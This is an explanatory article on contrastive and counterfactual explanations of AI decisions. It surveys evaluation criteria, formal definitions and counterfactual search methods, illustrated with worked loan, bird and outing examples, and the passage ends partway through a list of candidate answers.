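# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of AI decisions: what makes one good and how it is tested

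## Why this decision and not that one: the question and the terms

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are two ways to explain a single decision by an AI system. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the system produced one outcome rather than another. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input for which the system would have produced the other outcome. Both belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to explain the reasoning and behaviour of machine learning models in terms people can understand.

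Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and an applicant asks why it turned her down. She was hoping for an approval, so she is asking why the model refused the loan rather than approving it. She wants much less than a complete answer, which would cover every entry on her form, everything the model learned from past borrowers and all the arithmetic in between.

Researchers call the actual decision the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) took these terms from the philosopher Peter Lipton. People usually leave the foil unsaid, and one fact can have several foils. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) gives the example of leaves that turn yellow in November. Someone may wonder why they do so in November rather than in January, or why they turn yellow rather than blue, and an answer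 to one question will not generally answer the other. The loan applicant might likewise want to know why the bank refused her outright rather than offering her a smaller sum.

### A difference or a changed input

According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people often conflate contrastive and counterfactual explanations. In the paper's terms, contrastive explanations clarify the difference between two outcomes, while counterfactual explanations show how a minimal change to the input could lead to a different outcome.

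Contrastive and counterfactual answers to the same question can differ. Suppose the applicant has an ordinary income and three missed payments, and most of the people the model approves have the same income but no missed payments. A contrastive answer would point to the missed payments, because they separate her case from an approval. A counterfactual answer might be that she would have got the loan with 10,000 more in income. That can be true (enough income may outweigh missed payments in this model) even though her income did not distinguish her from most approved applicants. If the counterfactual had been that the model would have approved her with no missed payments, the two answers would have matched, which is probably why people confuse them.

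Let $f$ be the model and $x$ the applicant's details, so that $f(x)$ is the fact, "refuse". A counterfactual explanation is a second input $x'$ for which $f(x')$ is the foil, "approve". *Validity* requires that the model actually output "approve" when given $x'$.

The loan model is a *classifier*, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, called *classes*. Its classes are "approve" and "refuse", while a model that sorts photographs of birds might have a class for each species. A *feature* is a property of an input, such as income or age. A *heatmap* is an image that shows how much each region of the input counted towards a class. A *prototype* is a representative example, or part of one, that a model can compare with a new input. Part-prototype models classify images by detecting learned patches of this kind.

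Two more terms apply to counterfactuals in particular. A counterfactual is *plausible* if the changed input resembles cases that occur in the data, which rules out a 25-year-old with thirty years of employment. *Recourse* means steps a person can take to get a better decision.

### Twelve properties of a good explanation

In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) make the broadest attempt to spell out what makes an explanation good, and they supply most of the vocabulary for testing contrastive explanations. They argue that explainability is a matter of degree along several dimensions, and they name twelve, called the "Co-12" because each name begins with "co".

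| Group | Property | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model |
| | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| | Contrastivity | How well it discriminates between this outcome and others |
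| | Covariate complexity | How hard its features are to understand |
| Presentation | Compactness | Its size |
| | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| | Confidence | Whether it includes information about certainty |
| User | Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs |
| | Coherence | How well it agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs |
| | Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it or correct it |

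The list is based on a literature review by Nauta and colleagues, who searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, got 606 hits and kept 361. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method. Among those 312, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few individual examples that looked convincing. About 58% included quantitative measurements, and 22% included a user study. Only 23% of the user studies recruited experts in the field where the explanation was meant to help, so about one new method in twenty was tested with experts who might use it. Over the period, the share of papers with measurements rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

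Anecdotes are a poor test of an explanation because a reader who finds the explanation sensible has tested the classifier as much as the explanation. The review repeats a well-known example of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A heatmap that highlights the snow looks wrong to anyone who knows dogs, but it accurately explains a bad classifier. Nauta and colleagues therefore distinguish correctness from coherence and want researchers to measure each separately.

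### Four checks

Four of the review's measurement methods matter most for contrastive and counterfactual explanations. Two apply to a changed input, and the other two test whether an explanation is specific to its class.

**Counterfactual compactness** is how little the input has to change for the decision to be different. Researchers measure it by counting the features that differ between the original input $x$ and the changed input $x'$ (*sparsity*) or by computing a distance between the two (*proximity*). Smaller is better, except that a distance of zero would mean nothing has to change for a different decision, so the explanation would contain no contrast.

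**Pragmatism** is how costly or difficult it is for a person to act on the counterfactual. The evaluator assigns each feature a cost, drawing on knowledge of the field. The cost can be infinite, as it is for age, since nobody can get younger. It can also grow with the size of the change: an extra 5,000 in income is probably easier to come by than an extra 50,000. A simple way to combine the two is

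$$\text{cost}(x, x') = \sum_i c_i\,|x_i - x'_i|,$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit and features that stay the same are free.

Suppose that three different changes would each get our applicant her loan. She could earn 10,000 more, be five years younger, or earn 4,000 more and close one credit card. If we count changed features, the first two options tie for best because each changes only one. Now suppose we score the options by difficulty, with 1 point for every extra 1,000 in income, 2 points for closing a card, and an infinite score for becoming younger, since that is impossible. The first option scores 10, the second infinity and the third 6, so the third is now the best even though it is the least sparse. A method that looks only for the fewest changed features can therefore give people advice they can't use.

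**Target sensitivity** is whether the explanation for one class differs from the explanation for another. To test it, the experimenter uses the method to explain the classes "sparrow" and "finch" for the same photograph, then measures how far apart the two explanations are. A large difference is good. Nauta and colleagues found that researchers had applied this check only to heatmaps.

**Target discriminativeness** is whether another model or a person can identify the correct class from the explanation alone. The usual test is to train a second classifier on the explanations, without the original inputs, and count how often it names the correct class. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) also includes a version in which people guess the class.

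Neither of these last two checks can replace the other. If a method put random specks on its heatmaps, in a new pattern for each class, the heatmaps for "sparrow" and "finch" would differ greatly, but nobody could learn anything about the bird from them. A second classifier might recognise a sparrow from a heatmap that only traced the outlines of whatever was in the picture, but the method would draw the same outlines to explain "finch".

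Few papers in the review used any of the four. It lists eight papers for counterfactual compactness, two for pragmatism, six for target sensitivity and nine for target discriminativeness, compared with 39 that measured the size of an explanation. These counts are probably low for counterfactuals, because the search looked for forms of "explain" and "interpret" in titles and would have missed a paper with only "recourse" in its title.

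### Two meanings of "pragmatic"

Nauta and colleagues classify pragmatism under context, because how difficult a change is depends on who has to make it. They also say it bears on contrastivity and compactness. That seems right, because nobody can judge the difficulty of a change until somebody has named a foil, and a bigger change is harder, other things being equal. Nauta and Seifert accordingly use both pragmatism and counterfactual compactness to choose between counterfactual answers when a model allows several.

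Philosophers of explanation use "pragmatic" in a different sense, to describe how well an answer fits the question the listener has in mind. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) illustrates this without using the word. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a fine answer if the listener wonders why Elmo drank at all, but a poor one if she wonders why he drank water rather than tea, since thirst would have been a reason to drink either. "Because he hates tea" explains why he chose water over tea, but not why he drank at all.

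An explanation can be pragmatic in one of these senses and not the other. "The model would have approved you if you were five years younger" fits the applicant's question exactly, but she can't act on it. "Ask for half the amount and the bank will lend it" may be easy to act on, but it doesn't answer her question if she wanted to know what in her record counted against her. Researchers who evaluate counterfactuals use "pragmatism" to mean how easy the suggested change would be to make, and they generally take the foil as given.

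The cost version also has a weakness, because the applicant usually doesn't set the numbers. A single cost table for all borrowers treats raising income by 5,000 as equally hard for a nurse who can take extra shifts and a pensioner who can't work.

### A later regrouping

Similar doubts appear in how a more recent review treats context. In *Unifying VXAI* (the "V" stands for "evaluation"), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) gathered 362 publications that each proposed a metric for explanations or a variant of one. The total is close to the earlier review's 361 papers only by coincidence, as the two reviews used different inclusion criteria. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues included only metrics that can be computed without human subjects, merged them into 41 groups, and sorted the groups under seven aims: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

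Of the Co-12 properties that matter here, Dembinsky and colleagues merge compactness into parsimony and treat contrastivity as something that supports plausibility. They drop context because they consider it mostly covered by plausibility and otherwise too subjective to measure by proxy. They do keep some of the practical side of counterfactuals, since "actionability" is one of the 41 groups, with seven references. By "plausibility" they mean agreement with human expectations, which is close to what Nauta and colleagues call coherence. The plausibility of a counterfactual instead concerns its resemblance to real data.

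They put fidelity, the match between an explanation and the model's true reasoning, ahead of the other aims because an explanation that doesn't have to be correct could be anything. For a counterfactual, the corresponding minimum is validity, which means that the suggested change must alter the decision. A small change that is easy to make is worthless if the loan is still refused. They also observe that few metrics have a threshold for what counts as good, so it is hard to say more than that one method scores better than another.

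### What different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence includes formal proofs and benchmarks. A proof holds for every model that fits its assumptions, but does not establish whether any deployed model fits them. Benchmarks run several methods on the same data and can rank them by validity, sparsity or distance. In the final version of their review, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) warn that this comparison can be circular, because methods that generate counterfactuals often minimise the same distance that the benchmark measures.

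An experimenter can ask a language model for a counterfactual in words, feed the changed text back in and see whether the answer flips. This directly tests the counterfactual's validity for the model's own answer. Synthetic images allow a rarer kind of test, in which the experimenter decides which detail separates the classes and so knows what the explanation should pick out. The result means little unless the classifier learned to use that detail, which near-perfect accuracy usually indicates. Real photographs contain realistic clutter, but the experimenter usually can't be certain what the model should be using.

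Researchers need to test explanations with people to find out whether they help. Nauta and colleagues adopt a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim that separates experiments with lay people on simplified tasks from experiments with experts in a real application. Experiments with experts are more informative but cost more. Critics of user studies argue that participants favour simple explanations close to what they already expected, whether or not the model works that way. Rules for deployed decisions are a different kind of evidence. They establish what a lender or a public body owes a person it turned down, but a notice can satisfy the law without telling that person what to change.

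## What formal theory says about the best contrastive explanation

Most formal definitions of a contrastive explanation start from Peter Lipton's difference condition. It requires an answer to "why P rather than Q?" to cite a cause of P (the fact) that has no counterpart in the case of Q (the foil). Suppose the loan applicant asks why the bank refused her and not a neighbour with the same income. Her three missed payments can explain the contrast if he missed none, but her income can't, even if it counted against her.

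Without the word "counterpart", the condition would rule nothing out, because her income is hers and so is always absent from the neighbour's case. The test is whether he has something that plays the same role in his case.

Miller brought this idea into AI. On Lipton's view, a good answer can leave out everything that the fact and foil share. Miller also argued that people often prefer a contrastive explanation even when they haven't asked for one, and he adopted a distinction from the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. An *O-contrast* compares two objects ("why did the bank refuse her and not him?"), while a *P-contrast* compares two properties of one object ("why did the bank refuse her rather than approve her?"). In a P-contrast there is no second applicant, so someone has to decide which hypothetical approval to compare her refusal with.

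Lipton's condition leaves open how much an answer should cite. Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, say it should explain as many of the differences between fact and foil as possible, whereas most of the definitions below require as few as possible. Borg and Bex work in formal argumentation, where a program accepts or rejects arguments according to which ones attack which. Their contrastive explanation is whatever the case for the fact and the case against the foil have in common. They adapt an example from a system the Netherlands Police use to spot fraudulent webshops. A retracted complaint supports the conclusion that no investigation is due and undercuts the conclusion that the shop is fraudulent, so it is part of the explanation for why the system accepts the first conclusion and not the second. Because the framework records which arguments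 conflict, it can also supply a foil when the user hasn't named one.

### Smallest difference, fewest conflicts, most in common

*Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) turns Lipton's condition into a definition for description logic, a family of formal languages for stating general rules and facts about individuals. In the paper's example, an employer interviews anyone who is qualified and has published in a journal. Leading a research group or having funding makes a person qualified, and postdocs can't lead groups. Alice gets an interview and Bob doesn't. Alice has a journal paper, leads a research group and has a grant, while Bob is a postdoc with a conference paper.

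Explaining the two outcomes separately gives a poor contrast because the explanations can rely on different ways of being qualified. "Alice published in a journal and leads a group" explains her interview, while "Bob would have got one with a journal paper and some funding" explains his lack of one. Koopmann and colleagues therefore require one pattern that fits both people. They call the part that already holds for both the *commonality* (each published somewhere) and the part that holds only for Alice the *difference* (her venue is a journal, and she has funding). If the difference also held for Bob, the rules would give him an interview. An explanation can also include a *conflict*, a known fact about Bob that would have to be false. For example, if the explanation is that he would have needed to lead Alice's group, the conflict is that he is a postdoc.

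They then define three ways for an explanation to be best:

- It is *difference-minimal* if no other explanation has a smaller difference.
- It is *conflict-minimal* if no other has a smaller conflict.
- It is *commonality-maximal* if no other has a larger commonality.

The best answer can depend on which of these criteria is used, even for Alice and Bob. The answer that mentions funding and the answer that mentions leading a group are both difference-minimal. The funding answer has no conflict. The group answer has one, but it includes more that Alice and Bob have in common, since the group exists whoever leads it.

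"Smaller" also has two meanings. An explanation is smaller than another by *subset* if it contains only some of the other's items and no others, and by *count* if it has fewer items. For an example where the two differ, suppose a different employer interviews anyone with a staff referral, and also anyone with both a certificate and a portfolio. Alice has all three and Bob has none.

| Difference between Alice and Bob | Items | Minimal by subset? | Minimal by count? |
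|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate and portfolio | 2 | Yes | No |

The longer answer is minimal by subset because it needs both the certificate and the portfolio. Only the referral is minimal by count. The procedure of Koopmann and colleagues minimises by subset, testing items one at a time and discarding any that Bob could do without. If it starts with all three items and tests the referral first, it ends with the certificate and portfolio. If it tests the certificate first, it ends with the referral. So the order of testing can decide which answer Bob gets. Minimising by count would avoid this, but it is much harder to compute because a program may have to compare a great many combinations.

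A minimal difference can also be useless. The explanation "Alice got an interview and Bob didn't" is both difference-minimal and conflict-minimal, because it has a difference of one item and no conflict. Koopmann and colleagues can exclude it by allowing only explicitly recorded facts, or by also asking for the largest commonality. A conflict-minimal explanation may also have to include people or things that aren't in the data to avoid contradicting anything known about Bob, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

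That worst case may be rare. Koopmann and colleagues ran a prototype on generated problems from 81 knowledge bases, and the average difference was about one and a half items. Conflicts never appeared in the simpler of their two logics. They attribute much of this to how simple the data were, so the results are weak evidence about harder cases.

### The shortest reasons and the smallest change

In *Why this and not that?* by Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), the contrast between two cases comes with a separate statement of what they share. Take two cases $S$ and $S'$, where $S$ has property $\varphi$ and not $\psi$, and $S'$ has $\psi$ and not $\varphi$. The explanation is three formulas, $\theta$, $\theta'$ and $\chi$, such that

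$$S \models \theta \wedge \chi \models \varphi \wedge \neg\psi \quad\text{and}\quad S' \models \theta' \wedge \chi \models \neg\varphi \wedge \psi.$$

The symbol $\models$ means "guarantees" and $\wedge$ means "and". So $\theta$ together with $\chi$ is true of $S$ and guarantees the property of $S$, while $\theta'$ together with $\chi$ is true of $S'$ and guarantees the property of $S'$. The total length of the three formulas must be as small as possible. Among the shortest explanations, the best is the one with the largest shared part $\chi$.

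Geibinger and colleagues call a statement a *strong contrast* if it holds in every case of $\varphi$ and no case of $\psi$, and a *weak contrast* if it holds in every case of $\varphi$ but not every case of $\psi$. A *likeness* holds in every case of both. For example, "can't fly" is a likeness between cats and dogs, so it doesn't separate them, though it might help separate both from crows. They prove that when the question is about two whole categories, every clause of $\theta$ is at least a weak contrast and every clause of $\chi$ is a likeness. The proof depends on counting the shared part once. If it is counted separately for each side, the guarantee no longer holds, but strong contrasts become easier to pick out.

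When there is only one case to explain, the best contrastive explanation can be defined as either the shortest pair of reasons or the smallest change. Geibinger and colleagues show the difference with a toy classifier for seabirds. The classifier labels a bird a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak, and a seagull if it has no pouch, is small, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. Their example bird is large and white, with a pouch, webbed feet and no grey wing.

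The smallest change that would turn the pelican into a seagull is to remove its pouch and make it small, since it already has the white body and webbed feet. Choosing the shortest reasons gives a different answer. "It has a pouch" is enough to make the bird a pelican, and the shortest description that is enough for a seagull is "no pouch, small, grey wing", for a total of four items. Replacing the grey wing with the white body and webbed feet brings the total to five. The shortest reasons therefore suggest three changes when two are enough.

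This is the difference between contrastive and counterfactual explanations in the loan example. An applicant who wants to change a decision needs the smaller change. Geibinger and colleagues prove that, for a fully described case, a change that meets their smallest-change definition always alters the fewest features possible, a property called sparsity.

### Nine axioms that cannot all hold

Another way to find the best explanation is to list the properties it should have and work out which ones are compatible. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) do this in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* with nine axioms for an *explainer*, meaning any rule that takes a classifier and a case and returns a set of explanations, each of which is a set of feature values.

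Three of the axioms are general. *Success* requires every decision to have at least one explanation, *Non-Triviality* forbids empty explanations, and *Equivalence* requires cases with the same decision to have the same explanations.

Three more conditions suit explanations of the form "if it were not for this, the decision would have been different". *Feasibility* requires the case to have every value in the explanation, and *Coreness* requires every case with the same decision to have them all. *Sceptical Validity* requires the decision to change whenever all the values in the explanation are replaced with any others and the rest of the case stays the same.

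The last three suit answers of the form "if this were so, the decision would have been different". *Novelty* requires the answer to give values that the case lacks. *Weak Validity* requires that putting those values into this case changes the decision. *Strong Validity* requires that no case with those values gets the original decision.

Amgoud and Cooper illustrate the axioms with a small model that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity:

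| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | Beach | Beach | Beach |
| **Mild** | Mountain | Cinema | Cinema |
| **Freezing** | Cinema | Cinema | Mountain |

Formal work has identified seven sets of axioms that no explainer can satisfy in full. Some of the conflicts are obvious. For example, Feasibility requires an explanation to contain only values the case has, while Novelty requires it to contain only values the case lacks. Only an empty explanation can satisfy both, so the two axioms conflict if every decision must have a non-empty explanation.

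Other conflicts appear only in certain cases. Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity conflict when a model chooses an outing for a freezing day with a friend who likes reading. The model chooses the cinema, but it would also choose the cinema if the day were mild, if the friend liked climbing, or if the day were mild and the friend liked skiing. Every part of the case can therefore be changed in some way without changing the choice. Success, Novelty and Strong Validity conflict for a model that approves people who tick exactly one of two boxes. Someone who ticked neither could get approved by ticking either one, but ticking a box doesn't guarantee approval in general, because people who tick both are refused.

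Amgoud and Cooper also prove *representation theorems*, which show that an explainer satisfies a given group of axioms exactly when all its explanations are of a given type. Of the five types, "necessary" ones name values whose absence would change the decision, and "sufficient" ones name values whose presence would change it. The table applies each type to a case where the model chooses the mountain for a mild day with a friend who likes climbing.

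| Type | Axioms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | Coreness, Non-Triviality | None, as mountain days share no value |
| Local necessary | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | "Mild", "climbing" |
| Global sufficient | Strong Validity | "Hot", "reading", "mild and reading" |
| Sceptical sufficient | Novelty, Strong Validity | "Hot", "reading" |
| Credulous sufficient | Novelty, Weak Validity | "Hot", "reading", "freezing", "skiing" |

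"Freezing" is only a credulous reason because it changes this decision without ruling out the mountain in general. With a friend who likes skiing, the model chooses the mountain on a freezing day too. (Elsewhere in the literature "sufficient reason" often means a part of the case that guarantees the *actual* decision, which is nearly the opposite.)

Nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce credulous sufficient reasons. Amgoud and Cooper prove that an explainer satisfies Success, Novelty and Weak Validity exactly when it ranks the possible answers, places every change that works above everything else, and returns the top-ranked answers. Methods that minimise the changed features by subset, by count or by distance all do this and differ only in the ranking. The theorem doesn't determine which ranking to use, so it doesn't settle most disagreements about how counterfactuals compare.

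The paper's illustration contains a small error. For the freezing day with a friend who likes reading, it lists "hot" as the only answer with a minimal set of changed features. But replacing reading with skiing as what the friend likes also changes the decision and alters only one feature, so it belongs on the list by the paper's definition. The theorems do not depend on this.

Amgoud and Cooper conclude that necessary reasons, when they exist, seem to suit people better than sufficient ones. Necessary reasons are shorter and fewer, and each covers every alternative value. For example, on a hot day with a friend who likes climbing, "hot" is the only global necessary reason, while there are eight global sufficient ones. Amgoud and Cooper's argument relies on earlier findings that people like short explanations, and they didn't test it with users.

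It also works poorly for features that have an order, such as income. Suppose the loan applicant earns 30,000 and the model never penalises a higher income. Her income is not a necessary reason for the refusal, because the bank would still refuse her if she earned 20,000. Her three missed payments are not a necessary reason either, because the bank would still refuse her if she had missed four. In a model like this, there is no necessary reason for refusing an applicant who could do worse on every feature, which describes many of the people who are refused loans.

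The axioms also require only a *different* decision, without naming a foil. If someone asks why the model chose the mountain rather than the beach, "hot" is a correct answer and "reading" isn't, since a friend who likes reading would go to the cinema on a mild day. Geibinger and colleagues' definition includes the foil, so it avoids this problem.

### How much the listener gains

All of these definitions judge an explanation by its relation to the model or to the facts. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, judge it by what it does for the listener. They suppose that the listener is unsure which of several causal situations he is in and has a choice to make, with a pay-off for each action in each situation. For an answer $m$, the goodness is

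$$\text{Goodness}(m) = \sum_a \pi_L(a \mid m)\,R(a) \;-\; \sum_a \pi_{\text{Prior}}(a)\,R(a).$$

Here $R(a)$ is the pay-off of action $a$ in the actual situation, $\pi_L(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener takes that action after hearing the answer $m$, and $\pi_{\text{Prior}}(a)$ is the probability that he would have taken it without the answer. The value of an answer is the rise in the listener's expected pay-off, so if it is negative, he would have been better off without the answer.

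In one example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. If lateness is the only cause, apologising for that alone is worth 1 and bringing up the birthday as well is worth −1. If the birthday matters too, these pay-offs swap. Bob thinks the two situations are equally likely, so without more information, either choice has an expected pay-off of 0.

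Suppose Bob's lateness is the only cause, and Alice tells him, "because you were late". Taken literally, this gives Bob no new information, because he already knew his lateness was a cause. But he can reason that if the birthday had mattered, Alice would have mentioned it, because that would have led him to the right apology. So he apologises only for being late and gets 1, and the goodness of her answer is $1 - 0 = 1$. Earlier formal accounts would rule this answer out because they required an explanation to supply something the listener didn't know.

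A helpful answer and an unhelpful one can be the same length. In another of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, whose own roof is thatched, asks why. The fire needed both the thatch and the drought, but Bob doesn't know whether only thatch causes fires, only drought does, both are needed, or either is enough. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" are equally short and equally true, and each rules out one of the four possibilities. Bob is deciding whether to replace his roof, which has a payoff of 0. Keeping it has a payoff of 1 if only drought causes fires and −1 otherwise.

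Harding and colleagues show that the answer about the roof is more useful to him. To measure the difference, assume that he takes what he hears literally and chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e$ raised to its expected pay-off. With no answer, he has a 38% chance of keeping the roof. The answer about the roof lowers this to 27%, and the answer about the drought raises it to 42%. Since keeping the roof actually has a pay-off of −1, the answer about the roof leaves him about 0.11 better off on average than no answer, and the answer about the drought, though true, leaves him about 0.04 worse off.

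### Does the smallest difference help most?

It doesn't always. Suppose Bob wants a job with the employer who accepts either a referral or a certificate and portfolio. He knows nobody who works there, so he can't get a referral, and he is deciding whether to take a course that would give him a certificate and a portfolio. He knows that referrals work, but he thinks there is a 50% chance that certificates and portfolios count for nothing. The course is worth 1 to him if they count and −2 if they don't, and not taking it is worth 0. Left to himself, he wouldn't take the course, because its expected value is −0.5.

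"Alice had a referral" is the smallest difference by count. With that answer Bob stays at home, and its goodness is 0. "Alice had a certificate and a portfolio" is twice as long, but with it Bob takes the course, and its goodness is 1. If Bob had a friend at the firm, the short answer might well be better. Both answers satisfy Lipton's condition, and minimising by subset keeps both. Harding and colleagues account for length by treating it as a cost to the speaker. Here the longer answer is worth giving if its cost exceeds the short answer's by less than 1.

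The example also shows why it matters whose case the explainer changes. Without her referral, Alice would still get an interview because of her certificate and portfolio, and without those, she would still get one because of her referral. Under the simple "but for" test, something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, so neither counts as a cause. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, describe the same failure in formal argumentation, along with a related one in which removing a cause lets a backup take over. They propose changing several things at once where necessary and holding others at their actual values. Koopmann and colleagues avoid the difficulty here because they ask what to add to Bob's case, and he has no backup.

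The utility account requires more information than the others. The explainer has to know what the listener believes and what he is trying to decide, and a bank that sends out thousands of refusals seldom knows either. For such cases, Harding and colleagues propose a substitute called a *manipulation game*. The listener picks one factor to change and scores if the change would alter the outcome. His score is averaged over the circumstances that might have held. This favours causes that give people control, but it doesn't account for which factors a particular person can change.

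They also assume a cooperative speaker who knows the true causes. Without that assumption, the formula could give a high score to a false answer that happened to push the listener towards the right choice. An AI system that explains its own decisions might not meet this assumption, so fidelity has to be a separate requirement for such a system.

The theorems show that a bank can't promise every refused applicant an item in her own record such that any change to it would reverse the decision, because for some applicants no such item exists. They don't determine whether the bank should give those applicants a weaker answer or none. That depends on what applicants understand and use, and here the theorists rely on assumptions. Koopmann and colleagues expect smaller differences to be easier to understand, and Amgoud and Cooper expect people to prefer necessary reasons, but neither claim comes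 from an experiment with people who had a decision to contest.

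## How a system computes a counterfactual answer, and what benchmarks show

By Amgoud and Cooper's theorem, most counterfactual methods amount to ranking the changes that would alter a decision and returning the one at the top. A program therefore needs a way to find candidate changes and a number to rank them by. A small loan model is enough to show both. Suppose a bank gives each application the score

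$$f(x) = 0.05 \times \text{income} - 0.1 \times \text{debt} + 0.02 \times \text{months in job},$$

with money in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 1.5. Our applicant earns 40, owes 12 and has spent 6 months in her job. Her score is $2 - 1.2 + 0.12 = 0.92$, so the bank refuses her. A valid counterfactual has to raise the score by 0.58.

Researchers usually report validity as the share of a method's answers that reach the foil. For answers $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ to $n$ refused applicants,

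$$\text{validity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x'_k) \ge 1.5\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. DFKI, the German AI research centre that hosts an online catalogue of metrics for explanations, also lists versions that measure how near the model came to the foil. Those separate a near miss from a complete failure.

### Small steps towards the foil

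Many methods descend from a search that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). It looks for the changed input $x'$ with the lowest value of

$$L(x') = \lambda\,\big(f(x') - t\big)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term is a *loss*, which measures how far the model is from giving the foil. Here the target $t$ is 1.5. The second term is the distance from the original application, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss counts against that distance. To make money and months comparable, we can divide each change by the range $r_i$ of the feature in the data:

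$$d(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{r_i}.$$

Let the ranges be 100 for income, 40 for debt and 120 for months in the job. If the model's output varies smoothly, the program can search in four steps:

1. Start from a copy of the original application.
2. Work out how $L$ would change if each feature moved a little.
3. Move the features slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, and repeat until it stops falling.
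4. Check the decision. If the model still doesn't give the foil, raise $\lambda$ and search again.

For our applicant, the lowest point of $L$ depends on $\lambda$ as follows:

| $\lambda$ | Suggested rise in income | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.92 | Refuse |
| 1 | 9.6 | 1.40 | Refuse |
| 10 | 11.4 | 1.49 | Refuse |
| 100 | 11.58 | 1.499 | Refuse |

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the search returns the application she already sent in, which is compact but offers no contrast. Larger values of $\lambda$ give answers closer to the target of 1.5 but never reach it, because the squared loss becomes so small near the target that the last bit of income would add more to the distance than it takes off the loss. Someone who followed the third answer exactly would earn 11,400 more and be refused again.

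A programmer can avoid this by aiming slightly above the threshold. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) uses a *hinge loss*, which falls to zero only once the candidate has passed the threshold by a set margin.

The search changes income alone because that raises the score over the shortest distance. Raising the score by a full point takes 20 more in income (a distance of 0.2), 10 less in debt (0.25) or 50 more months (about 0.42), so replacing part of the income change with a change to another feature would add distance. This is why the $L_1$ or "Manhattan" distance, which adds up the absolute changes, tends to give sparse answers. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) says that Wachter and colleagues favoured it for that reason. The review lists three common alternatives. The $L_0$ distance counts the changed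 features, but it has no slope for the program to follow. The $L_2$ or Euclidean distance is smooth but spreads the change over several features, and $L_\infty$ measures only the largest single change.

The method lets a programmer add further terms to $L$, for example to keep the answer realistic. But it relies on the slope of the model's output, and many of the best models for tables of data are collections of decision trees, whose output is flat between sudden jumps. Features such as marital status are also difficult, because there are no small steps between "single" and "married".

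### Copying from a real case

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2022) finds a counterfactual without using slopes. It first finds the *nearest unlike neighbour*, the closest case in the training data that the model correctly puts in the other class. It then copies values from that neighbour into the original application, one feature at a time, until the decision changes. An answer always exists, because copying enough values makes the application identical to the neighbour, which already has the foil outcome.

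Suppose our applicant's nearest unlike neighbour earns 46, owes 8 and has been in his job for 30 months. He scores 2.1, and he repaid his loan. The program tries each of his three values in turn:

| Value copied | New score | Rise in score | Distance | Rise per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of 46 | 1.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 5.0 |
| Debt of 8 | 1.32 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| 30 months in job | 1.40 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 2.4 |

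None of these is enough, so the program keeps the best one and tries again with the remaining two. In the sparsity version, the best copy is the one with the largest rise in score, since big rises should reach the threshold in few steps. This version takes the 30 months first and then the lower debt, and ends at a score of 1.80. In the proximity version, the best copy is the one with the largest rise per unit of distance. This version takes the income first and then the debt, and ends at 1.62.

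Both answers change two features, but their distances are 0.30 and 0.16. Both are farther away than earning 11.6 more, which has a distance of 0.116. NICE tends to overshoot because it copies whole values and can't stop partway.

A third version aims for plausibility by using an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses a case and then tries to rebuild it. The network rebuilds typical cases better than odd ones, so the rebuilding error roughly measures how unusual a case is. The program multiplies the rise in score by the fall in this error. Because two negatives multiply to a positive, a copy that lowers the score and makes the case stranger can also get a high result. The fourth version skips the copying and returns the neighbour.

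Brughmans and colleagues show how the versions differ on a woman from a census dataset. She is 52, works 60 hours a week and has no capital gains, and the model predicts that she earns less than $50,000 a year. The sparsity and proximity versions both suggest $5,178 in capital gains. The plausibility version also adds two years to her age, presumably because people with capital gains tend to be older. She can only wait for that change. The neighbour differs in these ways and also works ten fewer hours a week, so the answer gets longer as it moves closer to a typical case.

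### Four answers to one refusal

Here are four ways for our loan applicant to gain the missing 0.58:

- **A:** earn 11.6 more.
- **B:** owe 5.8 less.
- **C:** stay in the job for 29 more months.
- **D:** earn 5 more and owe 3.3 less.

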